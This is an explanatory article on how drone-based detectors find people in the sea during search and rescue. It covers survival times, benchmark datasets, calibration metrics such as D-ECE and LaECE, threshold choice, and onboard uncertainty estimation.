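# Uncertainty in AI detection of people in the water from search-and-rescue drones

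## How a drone looks for a person in the water

A search-and-rescue drone looks for people in the water by passing camera images of the sea to a detector, a trained model that draws a box around each possible object and gives the box a class, such as "person" or "boat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A high score may trigger an alarm, a closer look by the drone or the release of a float. If no box appears, the search coordinator may move the drone on and count that patch of sea as searched. A detector can mistake a buoy for a person, which delays the search by a few minutes, or miss a swimmer, who may then drown. The coordinator therefore needs to know how strongly a score indicates that a person is there.

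A person in cold water needs to be found quickly because they lose the use of their hands and legs long before their heart stops. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch analysed 20 accidents from 2017 to 2021, and its *Planning and preparation vital to reduce man overboard fatalities* puts the average time before a person in cold water becomes unresponsive at under 11 minutes. In some cases the crew had four or five minutes. In water at about 4–10 °C, a person loses coordinated hand movement in less than five minutes, becomes unconscious in 30 to 60 minutes, and dies in one to three hours even with flotation, according to Minnesota Sea Grant's *Hypothermia*.

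Calculations of body cooling also give survival times in hours. *Changes in body core and body surface temperatures during prolonged swimming*, a case report on a cold-water swimmer, uses a formula that gives survival in minutes as 15 + 7.2/(0.0785 − 0.0034*T*), where *T* is the water temperature in °C. At 5 °C, the formula gives 132 minutes. Junaid and Mahmud-Or-Rashid (2024), in *Computational insights into survival durations and prehospital interventions in accidental cold-water immersion*, simulated the whole body and got 136 minutes in still fresh water at 5 °C and 111 minutes in salt water. Individuals vary a great deal. The swimmer in the case report outlasted the 2 hours 55 minutes that the formula predicted and finished with a core temperature of 36.3 °C.

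These figures overstate the chances of anyone without a life jacket. The National Center for Cold Water Safety points out that a person whose limbs have stopped working drowns as soon as they can no longer tread water, whatever their core temperature. In *Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool*, Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues (2009) therefore proposed showing search planners a survival probability that falls over time and includes early deaths from cold shock and swimming failure. MAIB's *Fall overboard from the crab potting vessel Amadeus (TH7)* describes such a case. A deckhand with no flotation device went into the North Sea just after midnight on 13 December 2023, became unresponsive within minutes, and was never found despite a major search. A drone may have an hour or more to find someone in a life jacket, but perhaps ten minutes to find someone without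 one.

### From launch to action

*Towards an Autonomous UAV-based System to Assist Search and Rescue Operations* (Feraru, Andersen and Boukas, 2020) describes an early version of the whole process for a drone kept in a dock on the ship. A man-overboard signal launches the drone. A drift model then estimates a spread of likely positions for the person, based on wind and current since the fall, and the drone flies a route over them.

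A rescue boat searches by steering triangles along the expected drift line, with its crew looking out from just above the waves. A drone's planner can be more selective. The planner at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) uses the ship's own wind and current data and avoids searching the same area twice, according to DTU's *Drones to the rescue* (2026). Avoiding a second search makes sense only if the first would have found the person. If the detector misses three in ten visible people, searching the same area again may be more useful than searching a new area further out.

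During the flight the camera records colour images, thermal images or both. Software resizes each frame or cuts it into tiles, and the detector returns its list of boxes. The software then discards near-duplicates and every box whose score falls below the alarm threshold. The choice of threshold matters because a flight produces so many frames that even rare errors add up. A 30-minute flight at 30 frames per second yields 54,000 frames, so if one frame in a thousand had a false box above the threshold, the operator would face 54 false alarms. For this reason, many systems link boxes across successive frames, which filters out brief detections such as a whitecap that lasts half a second.

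To confirm a possible detection, an operator then inspects the image, or the drone descends and looks again. A person or an automated system drops a float, sends coordinates or guides a boat only after this check.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a set of test images shows five people in the water, and the detector returns six boxes. Ranked by score, they look like this, with precision and recall worked out as if the alarm threshold sat just below each row:

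| Score | What is in the box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | person | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | person | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | buoy | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | person | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | whitecap | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | person | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

A box on a person is a true positive, a box on anything else is a false alarm, and a person without a box is a miss. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of people found, and the miss rate is one minus recall. With the threshold at 0.5, the operator sees four boxes, three on people and one on a buoy. Two of the five people are missed, so the miss rate is 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cuts the miss rate to 0.2 but raises the number of false alarms from one to two. The detector drew no box around the fifth person at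 any score, so no threshold would find them.

Average precision (AP) summarizes the table in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each person adds a fifth of the precision at the row where they appear, and the fifth person adds nothing, so AP is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0)/5 = 0.68. Researchers like AP because it lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold. A rescue crew has to choose one, and AP doesn't give the miss rate at that threshold. AP also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.68.

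Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the hand-drawn box divided by the total area they cover. AP50 counts a box as a match only if its IoU is at least 0.5. Small position errors lower the IoU much more for small targets. If the predicted box is off by one pixel sideways and one down, the IoU is still 0.91 for a 40-by-40-pixel box but only 9/23, or 0.39, for a 4-by-4 box. A useful sighting can therefore count as both a false alarm and a miss. Martinez-Esteso, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Maritime Search and Rescue Missions with Aerial Images*, that some researchers lower the limit to 0.2 for this reason.

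### Why the target is hard to see

Boxes that small can occur in practice. A lens described as "24 mm equivalent" has the same field of view as a 24 mm lens on a 36 mm-wide film frame, so looking straight down it covers a strip 36/24 = 1.5 times as wide as the drone's height. From 120 m, the strip is 180 m wide. Spread over 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers about 9 cm, and a head seen from above, say 15 by 20 cm, fills roughly two pixels each way. After fourfold downsampling, each pixel covers about 38 cm, and the head takes up only a fifth of one. If the software shrinks the frame before detection, most of that detail is permanently lost. Downsampling inside the network does less damage because the learned features may retain some trace of a bright dot, but a head this small has little detail to retain. Flying lower puts more pixels on the head but narrows the strip.

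Many other things at sea can look like a head in drone footage. *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) lists reflections and shadows that can cause false alarms or misses, and waves and foam that hide people completely. Glare can white out the patch of water where the person is and, at the same time, cause false alarms by scattering bright specks around it. Whitecaps are about the size and brightness of a head, and they appear and vanish from frame to frame. The survey adds debris, buoys, rocks and marine animals to the list. The person's appearance also varies, since someone conscious may wave and splash, while someone unconscious may float face down with most of the body under the surface.

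Thermal cameras help at night and against glare, but water blocks the long-wave infrared they rely on, so they pick up only what is above the surface. Often that is just a wet head, which cools towards the temperature of the water and disappears briefly when waves wash over it. The survey reports that a thermal classifier by Rodin and colleagues (2018) gave inconsistent results because motion blur distorted the shapes of objects. Near-infrared is a promising compromise, since the sea looks dark in it and swimmers look bright. Varga and colleagues collected 432 multispectral images that include near-infrared, but their detection benchmark uses only the colour channels.

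### SeaDronesSee and MOBDrone

Much of what is known about how well detectors perform comes from two public datasets. For one of them, SeaDronesSee, boats carried more than 20 test subjects into open water on several days, and Varga and colleagues filmed them with quadcopters and a fixed-wing drone from heights of 5 to 260 m, at angles from horizontal to straight down. Subjects could choose whether to wear life jackets. The annotators used six classes: swimmers (in the water without a life jacket), floaters (in the water with one), people on boats with life jackets, people on boats without them, boats, and loose life jackets. The full dataset has over 54,000 frames, of which the single-image detection task uses only 5,630.

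The original AP50 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, belong to the history of the field by now, but the pattern across classes is instructive:

| Detector | Swimmer | Floater | Boat | Loose life jacket | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNeXt-101) | 0.781 | 0.824 | 0.967 | 0.006 | 2 |
| CenterNet (Hourglass-104) | 0.651 | 0.736 | 0.958 | 0.003 | 6 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 0.653 | 0.551 | 0.955 | 0.001 | 26 |
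| CenterNet (ResNet-18) | 0.209 | 0.219 | 0.819 | 0.004 | 78 |

Boats are easy for detectors to find. Five of the six detectors in the paper, all but EfficientDet-D0, scored lower on swimmers than on floaters, who wear life jackets. This is expected, since an orange life jacket is easier to see than a head. The best model ran at two frames per second on a desktop graphics card, far too slow for live video from a moving drone.

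A separate video test in the same paper is more useful to a rescuer than the AP table, because it merged swimmers and floaters into one class and counted errors at a fixed setting. The best tracker found 85.5% of the appearances of people in the water and missed 3,550. Its precision was 74.2%, with 7,271 false detections. These counts are per frame, so a person missed in one frame may well be detected in the next.

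Varga and colleagues split each video into consecutive parts for training, validation and testing. This keeps most neighbouring frames in the same set, but the same swimmers, on the same day and in the same light, can appear in both the training and test data. A high test score therefore shows that the detector works on more of the same footage, which is less demanding than a search in other weather.

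*MOBDrone* (Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues, 2022) focuses on people who fall from a ship without a life jacket and may be unconscious, a case that SeaDronesSee covers less well. Two professional divers, a man and a woman, acted out scenes off one closed beach near Pisa in which they swam, waved, floated on their backs or face down, or were partly submerged. One drone filmed them from 10 to 60 m, mostly straight down. The dataset has 66 clips and 126,170 frames, with five classes (person, boat, surfboard, wood, life buoy). More than a quarter of the frames show none of these objects, which is valuable because most of a real search is over empty water.

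Cafarelli and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, without retraining them on images of the sea. The best, VarifocalNet, reached an AP50 of 0.378 overall. It scored 0.973 at 10 m and 0.205 at 60 m, although the 10 m figure comes from a single clip of 958 frames and the decline is uneven (0.400 at 30 m, then 0.540 at 40 m). VarifocalNet put a box on 82% of the people but labelled only 28.5% of them "person". It labelled another 27% as birds and 19% as aeroplanes. Seen from straight above, a swimmer with outstretched arms looks rather like a bird or an aeroplane, and everyday photographs seldom show people from that angle. An alarm triggered only by the "person" label would have missed most of the people VarifocalNet detected.

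SeaDronesSee shows no such decline with height. Its best detector scored 0.568 below 56 m and 0.783 above 208 m, averaged over classes. The high images were mostly taken looking straight down, and the mix of cameras and objects probably changes with height as well, so these scores don't establish that swimmers become easier to see from further up.

Scores on SeaDronesSee have risen a lot since. The best AP50 in the survey by Martinez-Esteso and colleagues is 0.916, averaged over classes, for ABT-YOLOv7, a 2023 model from the YOLO family of fast single-pass detectors. It ran at 7.5 frames per second. YOLOv7-sea, which uses images 2,400 pixels wide, scored 0.907, and Sea-YOLOv5s, which uses images 640 pixels wide, scored 0.582. The models differ in other ways too, and Martinez-Esteso and colleagues warn that the results may not all come from the same data splits, but the gap is consistent with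 larger images leaving more pixels on each object. The averages also include boats, so ABT-YOLOv7's score for swimmers alone could be lower than 0.916.

### Systems that alert and systems that act

Two prototypes reported in 2026 differ at the confirmation step. Asianet Newsable describes one, a pair of drones built by students at the Indian Naval Academy. A quadcopter searches with optical and thermal cameras, and a YOLO model flags possible people in the live feed. A hexacopter then flies out with a lifebuoy and drops it only when an operator gives the command. If the detection is a false alarm, the hexacopter makes an unnecessary flight but keeps the lifebuoy on board. At its top speed of 40 km/h, it needs 15 minutes to reach the edge of its stated 10 km radius, which is longer than the average person in MAIB's cases stayed responsive. The round trip would take 30 minutes, exceeding its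 25-minute endurance.

The Danish team wants the drone to work without a human operator. In New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships*, the drone is meant to launch from the moving ship once someone confirms the man-overboard event, fly to the predicted drift zone, scan it, identify the person, drop an inflatable life jacket with a GPS transmitter and guide the rescue boat to them. The case for removing the operator rests on speed and on the life jacket, which can extend survival at 4–10 °C from 30–60 minutes to as much as three hours, according to figures New Atlas reports. The prototype weighs 24.8 kg, flies for 30 minutes and can search up to one square kilometre. An earlier paper on the aircraft, *UAV Design for Fully Autonomous Man Overboard Detection* (2024), describes a method that adjusts altitude and camera angle to save power while preserving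 the sensors' ability to detect a person.

DTU says that tests so far show the drone would locate more than 80% of people in distress. The university published that figure without the number of trials, the sea state or the number of false alarms, and did not say whether it covers the detector, the drift estimate or both together. In testing over the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, the target was a mannequin in a heated vest, which is easier for a thermal camera to detect than a wet head. The number of false alarms matters as much as the 80% for a drone that acts alone, because it could mistake a buoy for a person and drop a life jacket there instead of beside the person in the water.

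## What a confidence score claims and how to check it

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 on a box means a 90% chance that a person is there. Training raises scores on people and lowers them on background, which can produce a detector that ranks boxes well but gives scores that are far too high. To check the scores, a tester collects many detections with roughly the same score, looks up what was in the water each time, and compares the share that were people with the score.

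A detector is calibrated if, for every *p* between 0 and 1, a fraction *p* of the detections with score *p* are correct. This is written P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*. For example, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* that 90 of 100 detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. The definition applies to groups of detections because any single box is either on a person or not.

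Suppose test flights produce 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9, of which 700 are people and 300 are buoys, birds and foam. The share correct is 0.7, so the detector is overconfident by 0.2 at this score. A reliability diagram shows the same comparison across the whole range of scores. To draw one, the tester sorts detections into bins by score and plots the share correct in each bin against its mean score. A calibrated detector gives points along the diagonal. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) explains, for driving detectors, that points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The bin in the example is below the diagonal, at 0.9 across and 0.7 up.

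Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *s*|

The sum runs over the bins. For each bin, *n* is the number of detections, *a* is the share that are correct and *s* is the mean score. *N* is the total number of detections. If the 1,000 detections were a quarter of the total, their bin would add 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the ECE.

ECE weights each bin by the number of boxes in it, so it can be low even when the scores that raise alarms are badly calibrated. For example, a detector might draw 9,800 boxes, mostly on waves, with perfectly calibrated scores near 0.05, and raise 200 alarms with a score of 0.9, half of them false. Its ECE would be only 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) therefore also reports an average calibration error, which weights every bin equally and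 would be 0.2 in this example.

The number of bins also affects the measured calibration error. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident detections can cancel out. A narrow bin may hold so few detections that its accuracy varies widely by chance. With ten detections at 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated detector's measured accuracy will differ from 0.9 by at least 0.1 about 61% of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the ranking of models depended on the variant of ECE, although its main conclusions held for every variant. *Beyond Classification* (2023) uses a smooth density estimate instead of bins.

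The Brier score also needs no bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one. For the 1,000 detections it is (700 × 0.1² + 300 × 0.9²)/1,000 = 0.25. Changing their score from 0.9 to 0.7 would make them calibrated and lower the Brier score to 0.21, an improvement equal to the square of the 0.2 gap. The remaining 0.21 is there because giving every box a score of 0.7 doesn't separate people from buoys. A better detector might give half the boxes 0.95 and the other half 0.45, with 95% of the first half and 45% of the second correct. Its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would drop to about 0.15.

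All of these figures depend on the mix of people and clutter in the test footage. If a real search covers ten times as much empty sea per person as the test flights did, the same detector would produce about 3,000 false boxes with a score of 0.9 for every 700 correct ones. Boxes with that score would then be right 19% of the time.

### What counts as a correct detection

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is right or wrong. A detector returns a varying number of boxes, some of which contain no object, and it misses some people. Küppers and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with precision and called the resulting measure detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). A box is correct if its class is right and its IoU is above a chosen limit.

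D-ECE depends strongly on the choice of limit. Küppers and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN detector on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and measured a D-ECE of 19.2% with the limit at 0.6 and 32.5% with the limit at 0.75. The detector and its scores were the same both times, so the difference arose only because the definition of "correct" changed.

D-ECE can also account for a box's position and size. The tester bins detections by score and by the box's centre, width or height, and compares precision with score inside each combination. For one detector, Küppers and colleagues found that the error grew towards the edges of the image. Size mattered even more for another detector, SSD, whose error across score and box size was 11.4%. A correction based on the score alone brought SSD's overall error down to 1.3% but left the error across score and box size at 10.7%. A correction that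 also used box size cut the latter to 4.7%. A drone crew could have the same problem if the scores were right on average but too high for distant swimmers who fill only a few pixels. Many later researchers bin by score alone, which would hide this problem.

A person's surroundings also affect the score. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone images taken over land from 60 to 130 m. They cut out people who barely stood out from their background and pasted them into images where people stood out clearly. The scores rose by 0.15 on average, after allowing for the effect of pasting itself, though the study had only 44 such cases.

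*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) objects that two detectors can have the same precision while one draws much better boxes. Its localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) compares the score in each bin with the bin's precision multiplied by the average IoU of its correct boxes, then averages over classes. If 80% of the boxes in a bin are correct and their average IoU is 0.75, the score should be 0.6.

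That makes sense for a car that has to steer around a pedestrian, but it has a serious drawback for a search at sea, because the score no longer gives the chance that a person is there. A detector generally can't satisfy both definitions at once. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) corrected one detector's scores to match precision, and D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points while LaECE rose from 13.2 to 15.7. When they corrected the scores for LaECE instead, LaECE fell to 8.9, but D-ECE was 10.2.

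Any rule based on overlap is unreliable for small targets. In Zhang and Su's images, the smallest people fill about 4 by 12 pixels, and a box of the right size that is two pixels off sideways and one down has an IoU of only 0.30. They proposed a similarity based on distance, the normalized Wasserstein distance (NWD). For boxes of equal size it is exp(−*d*/*C*), where *d* is the distance between the centres in pixels and *C* is a constant for the dataset, here 15.6. The same box then scores 0.87. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% counted as correct under NWD. Under IoU, all of these would have counted as false alarms, and the detector's high scores for them would have looked overconfident.

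However, NWD can count a box as correct even if it doesn't touch the person. With the limit at 0.5, a box of the right size can be up to 10.8 pixels away from a person who is only 4 pixels wide. This is probably acceptable for a rescuer, since 10.8 pixels is about a metre at 9 cm per pixel. A limit in metres would be easier to justify, and driving research already has a precedent in the nuScenes dataset, which matches by distance between centres. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses this matching rule to compute both D-ECE and LaECE.

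### Faults in earlier evaluations

Kuzucu and colleagues re-examined the usual way of comparing calibration methods and found that several published rankings depended on the test procedure. Researchers usually computed D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.30 but average precision on the top 100 boxes per image, so the two figures described different sets of detections. The fixed cut-off of 0.30 also favoured particular models. Cal-DETR, a detector trained for calibration, performed best at 0.30, but at every other cut-off they tried, a simple correction applied after training performed better.

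Researchers had also been fitting these corrections on a different dataset from the one they tested on, which made the corrections look weak. A correction fitted on Objects365 worsened the detector's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 14.2, while the same method fitted on held-out COCO images reduced it to 1.3. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the standard detector used for comparison had been trained too little. Larger images and longer training cut its D-ECE from 13.8 to 2.9, below the 4.0 that Cal-DETR reached under the same training regime.

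Their remaining objection was that D-ECE ignores how well a box fits, and they proposed making the score equal the IoU. That would work badly for a drone search, because a 4-by-4-pixel box that is off by one pixel sideways and one down would have to score 0.39, however certain it was that the box contained a person. They also recommended choosing the threshold separately for each detector and evaluating calibration and accuracy on the boxes that pass it, and both recommendations suit drone searches well.

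Without such a threshold, calibration error is easy to manipulate. Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output. Because these boxes are wrong, a score of zero is perfectly calibrated, and LaECE improved as more were added. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) describes the opposite trick of discarding nearly all predictions and keeping a few safe ones. The paper also shows why low scores are hard to interpret in the DETR family of detectors. Training leads these models to give one box per object a meaningful score and to push the scores of duplicate boxes towards zero, even when the duplicates are accurately placed. A score of 0.05 may therefore belong to a doubtful object or to a duplicate box on an obvious one.

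### A calibrated detector can miss most of the people

Suppose 100 people are visible in a set of images, and the detector outputs 40 boxes, each with a score of 0.95. If 38 boxes are on people and two are on buoys, the share correct is 38/40 = 0.95, which matches the scores, so D-ECE is zero. The detector missed the other 62 people, but no calibration measure computed only from boxes would reflect this miss rate of 0.62.

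Correcting the scores can't help those 62 people, because the detector gave them no scores to correct. Küppers and colleagues calibrated against precision for this reason, since calibrating against recall would require scores for the objects the detector missed. The failure here is in emission coverage, the share of people for whom the detector outputs anything. Averaging the error image by image doesn't account for the missed people either. Zhang and Su average this way because an operator inspects images rather than boxes, but their formula leaves out images without detections, even when there is a swimmer in the frame.

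Real detectors show a milder form of the same thing. Kuzucu and colleagues calibrated Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors available to them. At its best threshold, it missed 22.7% of the objects in everyday photographs, and 89.9% of its detections were correct. Most people in those photographs appear far larger than a head seen from 120 m.

Park and colleagues proposed a measure that includes missed objects. For each real object, their object-level calibration error averages the scores of the boxes that overlap it and computes a Brier score, with the full penalty of 1.0 if no box overlaps. In the example, with one class and one overlap limit, the result is (38 × 0.05² + 62 × 1)/100 = 0.62, a high error that reflects the 62 missed objects. But a false alarm on open water overlaps no real object, so it does not add to the error, and raising every score to 1.0 would improve the result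 slightly. The measure therefore can't replace a check of whether 0.95 means 95%. Reporting D-ECE next to the miss rate is simpler and separates miscalibration from missed objects. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) make a similar distinction, treating an undetected road user as "existence uncertainty", separate from uncertainty about an object's class or motion.

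Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed that newer image classifiers made fewer errors than older ones but gave less trustworthy probabilities. Average precision measures a third property, ranking quality, which is whether people get higher scores than buoys. A detector that gives every person 0.52 and every buoy 0.51 ranks them perfectly, but its scores are useless as probabilities. If 70% of the detected objects are people, a detector that gives every object 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank people above buoys.

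### Is a well-chosen threshold enough?

Calibration matters because a crew's response to a box should depend on how likely it is to contain a person and on the consequences of missing a person or responding to a false alarm. A calibrated score gives that likelihood, at least in conditions like those of the test. The crew can then weigh the consequences to decide which scores deserve a response, and decide again if the consequences change. They can't do this with uncalibrated scores, because a score of 0.9 might mean a 70% or a 19% chance that the box contains a person.

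A detector engineer may well argue that the crew only needs to know which boxes to look at, not how likely each one is to be correct. If the action and conditions are fixed, an engineer can try every threshold on held-out footage, count the misses and false alarms at each, and pick the best. This depends only on the order of the scores, as does average precision.

In experiments, recalibration has reduced calibration error without changing detection performance. When Kuzucu and colleagues cut D-ECE from 12.8 to 1.3, average precision stayed at 44.1. Oksuz and colleagues cut the LaECE of a Faster R-CNN detector from 43.3% to 17.7%, but its combined error for misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes stayed at 74.7%. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports a drop in D-ECE from 0.153 to 0.022, while the area under the precision-recall curve stayed at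 0.920. A crew with a properly tuned threshold would have gained nothing from any of these improvements. Corrections that use box size or position are an exception, because they can change the ranking by moving a small box above a large one.

Threshold tuning also has the advantage that the miss rate at a given threshold stays the same when the search covers more empty sea, because it depends on how the detector scores people. More empty sea does lower the probability that a detection scored 0.9 is a person, as the fall from 70% to 19% showed.

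The objection no longer holds once the system has to combine scores. Suppose a colour camera and a thermal camera both give the same spot a score of 0.8, a person and clutter were equally likely there beforehand, and the two detectors err independently. If the scores are calibrated, each gives odds of 4 to 1 that the spot is a person, and together they give 16 to 1, or 94%. If detections at 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Both detectors could rank their own boxes perfectly in either case, so good ranking doesn't show which figure is right.

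The same difficulty arises when comparing areas. A drone with enough battery for one closer look may have to choose between a detection scored 0.8 from the colour camera in one area and a detection scored 0.6 from the thermal camera in another. If the colour detector is right half the time at 0.8 and the thermal detector is right three-quarters of the time at 0.6, the drone should check the thermal detection. For the same reason, a search map, which holds a probability for each patch of sea, needs probabilities as input. It also needs the rate at which the detector misses people, because most patches never produce a detection.

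Even if scores are calibrated, a system can't safely combine them without accounting for errors that repeat from frame to frame. For example, ten successive frames of one patch of glare might each produce a box with a score of 0.8. Multiplying the odds as if the frames were independent would give about a million to one in favour of a person.

Changes in how selective a crew must be are a weaker argument for calibration than they first appear. Early in a search, a crew may check every faint sighting, but an hour later, with one battery left, it may have to be choosier. If conditions stay fixed, an engineer can prepare for this with a table of the misses and false alarms at every threshold, from which the crew picks a new one. That table also serves as a calibration table, because the difference between neighbouring rows shows how many more people and false alarms a slightly lower threshold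 would bring in, and therefore what share of detections near that score are correct.

The Indian Naval Academy's pair of drones mainly needs a tuned threshold with a measured miss rate, because an operator looks at flagged sightings and decides whether to drop the lifebuoy. An autonomous drone like DTU's needs scores that can be used as probabilities if it has to merge sensor data and choose where to look next. Both systems need held-out footage that resembles the actual search. In the Objects365 experiment, thresholds as well as scores were worse when tuned on the wrong dataset, and the detector's combined error on COCO rose from 57.3% to 61.5%.

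## Estimating uncertainty on board and when conditions change

A detector's confidence scores may match how often it is right on held-out footage, but they can stop matching when the light, the sea state or the drone's height changes. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the data used to train or calibrate a detector and the conditions in which it works. Almost every real search involves one, because nobody can film the exact conditions in advance. Engineers can correct the scores, have the onboard computer estimate how uncertain each score is, or check whether the incoming images still resemble the training images.

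### Uncertainty in the image and in the model

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. If glare has whited out a patch of water, or a head covers only two by two pixels, more training data won't reveal what is there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model. For example, if its training images showed calm lakes but no grey, choppy sea, adding images of that kind of sea would reduce the uncertainty.

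The division is hard to apply to a half-submerged head. Suppose a detector gives a dark speck of four pixels a score of 0.4 from a height of 120 m. The uncertainty seems to come from the image, but it is irreducible only for that camera at that height. If the drone descends to 30 m, the same head fills 16 times as many pixels. The training data may also have included few half-submerged heads. The only way to find out whether thousands more would have taught the detector to recognise the speck is to collect them and retrain it.

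The usual measurements don't separate the two parts cleanly either. Mutual information, for example, compares several predictions for the same object. If ten slightly different versions of a detector all give the speck 0.5, the mutual information is zero. If five give it 0.95 and five give it 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1 because their predictions differ so much. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses mutual information, as is common, to measure uncertainty in the model, but *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure uncertainty in the image.

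The distinction still helps a crew decide what to do, because flying lower adds pixels but not training data. If the score is still 0.4 once the speck fills 64 pixels, the detector probably lacks suitable training images, and an operator should look at the picture.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

The methods that need the least computation adjust the detector's scores without changing the detector. Temperature scaling converts each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides them by a number *T*, and converts the result back to a score. An engineer picks the *T* that best fits the outcomes on held-out footage. If detections scored 0.9 are right 70% of the time, their log-odds are 2.20 but should be 0.85, so a *T* of 2.6 corrects them. The same *T* lowers 0.95 to 0.76, leaves 0.5 unchanged and raises 0.1 to 0.3. If the detector was also overconfident at 0.1, raising those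 scores makes them less accurate. Platt scaling also adds an offset to the log-odds, which can lower all the scores.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It calculates the share of detections that were correct at each score, then merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher one has a lower share correct. If equal numbers of detections at 0.6 and 0.7 were right 50% and 40% of the time, both scores become 0.45. The steps can follow any rising curve, but fitting them takes more held-out detections than fitting a single *T*, and detections on the same step get the same score, so their ranking is lost. All three corrections need very little computation on a drone, since each box takes only a short calculation or a table lookup.

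A correction fitted to mixed footage may not suit every condition in it. Zhang and Su fitted temperature scaling on 290 held-out thermal images, then compared three groups of test images sorted by how strongly people stood out from the background. When they used overlap to decide whether a box was correct, the average error fell from 0.076 to 0.072 in the low-contrast group but rose from 0.068 to 0.083 in the high-contrast group. The error fell in all three groups when they used their distance-based rule instead. A team could therefore accept or reject the same correction depending on how it defines a correct box.

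Zhang and Su also reduced the calibration error by randomly changing the brightness of each 32-by-32-pixel block in the training images. This broke the link between a person's apparent warmth and that of the ground nearby. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the calibration error in the low-contrast group from 0.073 to 0.049, while AP50 fell only from 0.928 to 0.925. A detector that relies less on the background should be well suited to the sea, where the background changes with the wind. However, the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work in a new place.

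### Running the detector several times

Adjusting confidence scores gives every box scored 0.8 the same corrected value, whether it shows a swimmer in familiar light or a strange shape in fog. Several methods try to distinguish these cases by running different versions of the detector on the same frame and measuring how much the results vary.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several versions of a detector from a single network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during use. The computer passes each frame through the network perhaps ten times with different units off, averages the scores and records their spread.

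Each pass of a detector returns its own list of boxes, so software must work out which boxes belong to the same object. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which groups boxes that overlap strongly and have the same class, then averages their positions. The spread of positions within a group shows how uncertain the object's position is, which an ordinary score does not. But small shifts greatly change the overlap between boxes on tiny targets, so boxes on one swimmer could end up in separate groups, and the software might then report the swimmer as several doubtful objects.

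Dropout is easy to add but gives a rough estimate of uncertainty. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), it often underestimates the uncertainty in the model, and the result depends on the dropout rate. It also works poorly in the convolutional layers of image networks because neighbouring units carry similar information, so one variant switches off whole regions. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, instead skip entire blocks of layers at random. On everyday photographs, this gave slightly better calibration than ordinary dropout.

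The main drawback is that processing time grows in proportion to the number of passes. With ten full passes per frame, the SeaDronesSee detector ABT-YOLOv7 would slow from 7.5 frames per second to 0.75. A widescreen image taken from a height of 120 m covers about 100 m along the flight path, so at 10 m/s a swimmer would appear in about 8 processed frames, down from 76. Because waves hide swimmers intermittently, processing fewer frames would remove most of the chances to catch one in view.

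A deep ensemble trains several copies of the detector from different random starting weights and runs them all. Ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout, but five copies need five times the training, memory and computing time of one. In a medical imaging experiment, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* found that a five-member ensemble took about four times as long to run as a dropout model.

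Yang and colleagues avoid much of this computation in DETR-type detectors, which find objects by applying a set of learned "queries" to features of the image. Their method applies several independent sets of queries to the same features, so the computationally heavy image processing runs only once. It performed about as well as dropout on street scenes and everyday photographs, and combining it with dropout beat full ensembles on several measures.

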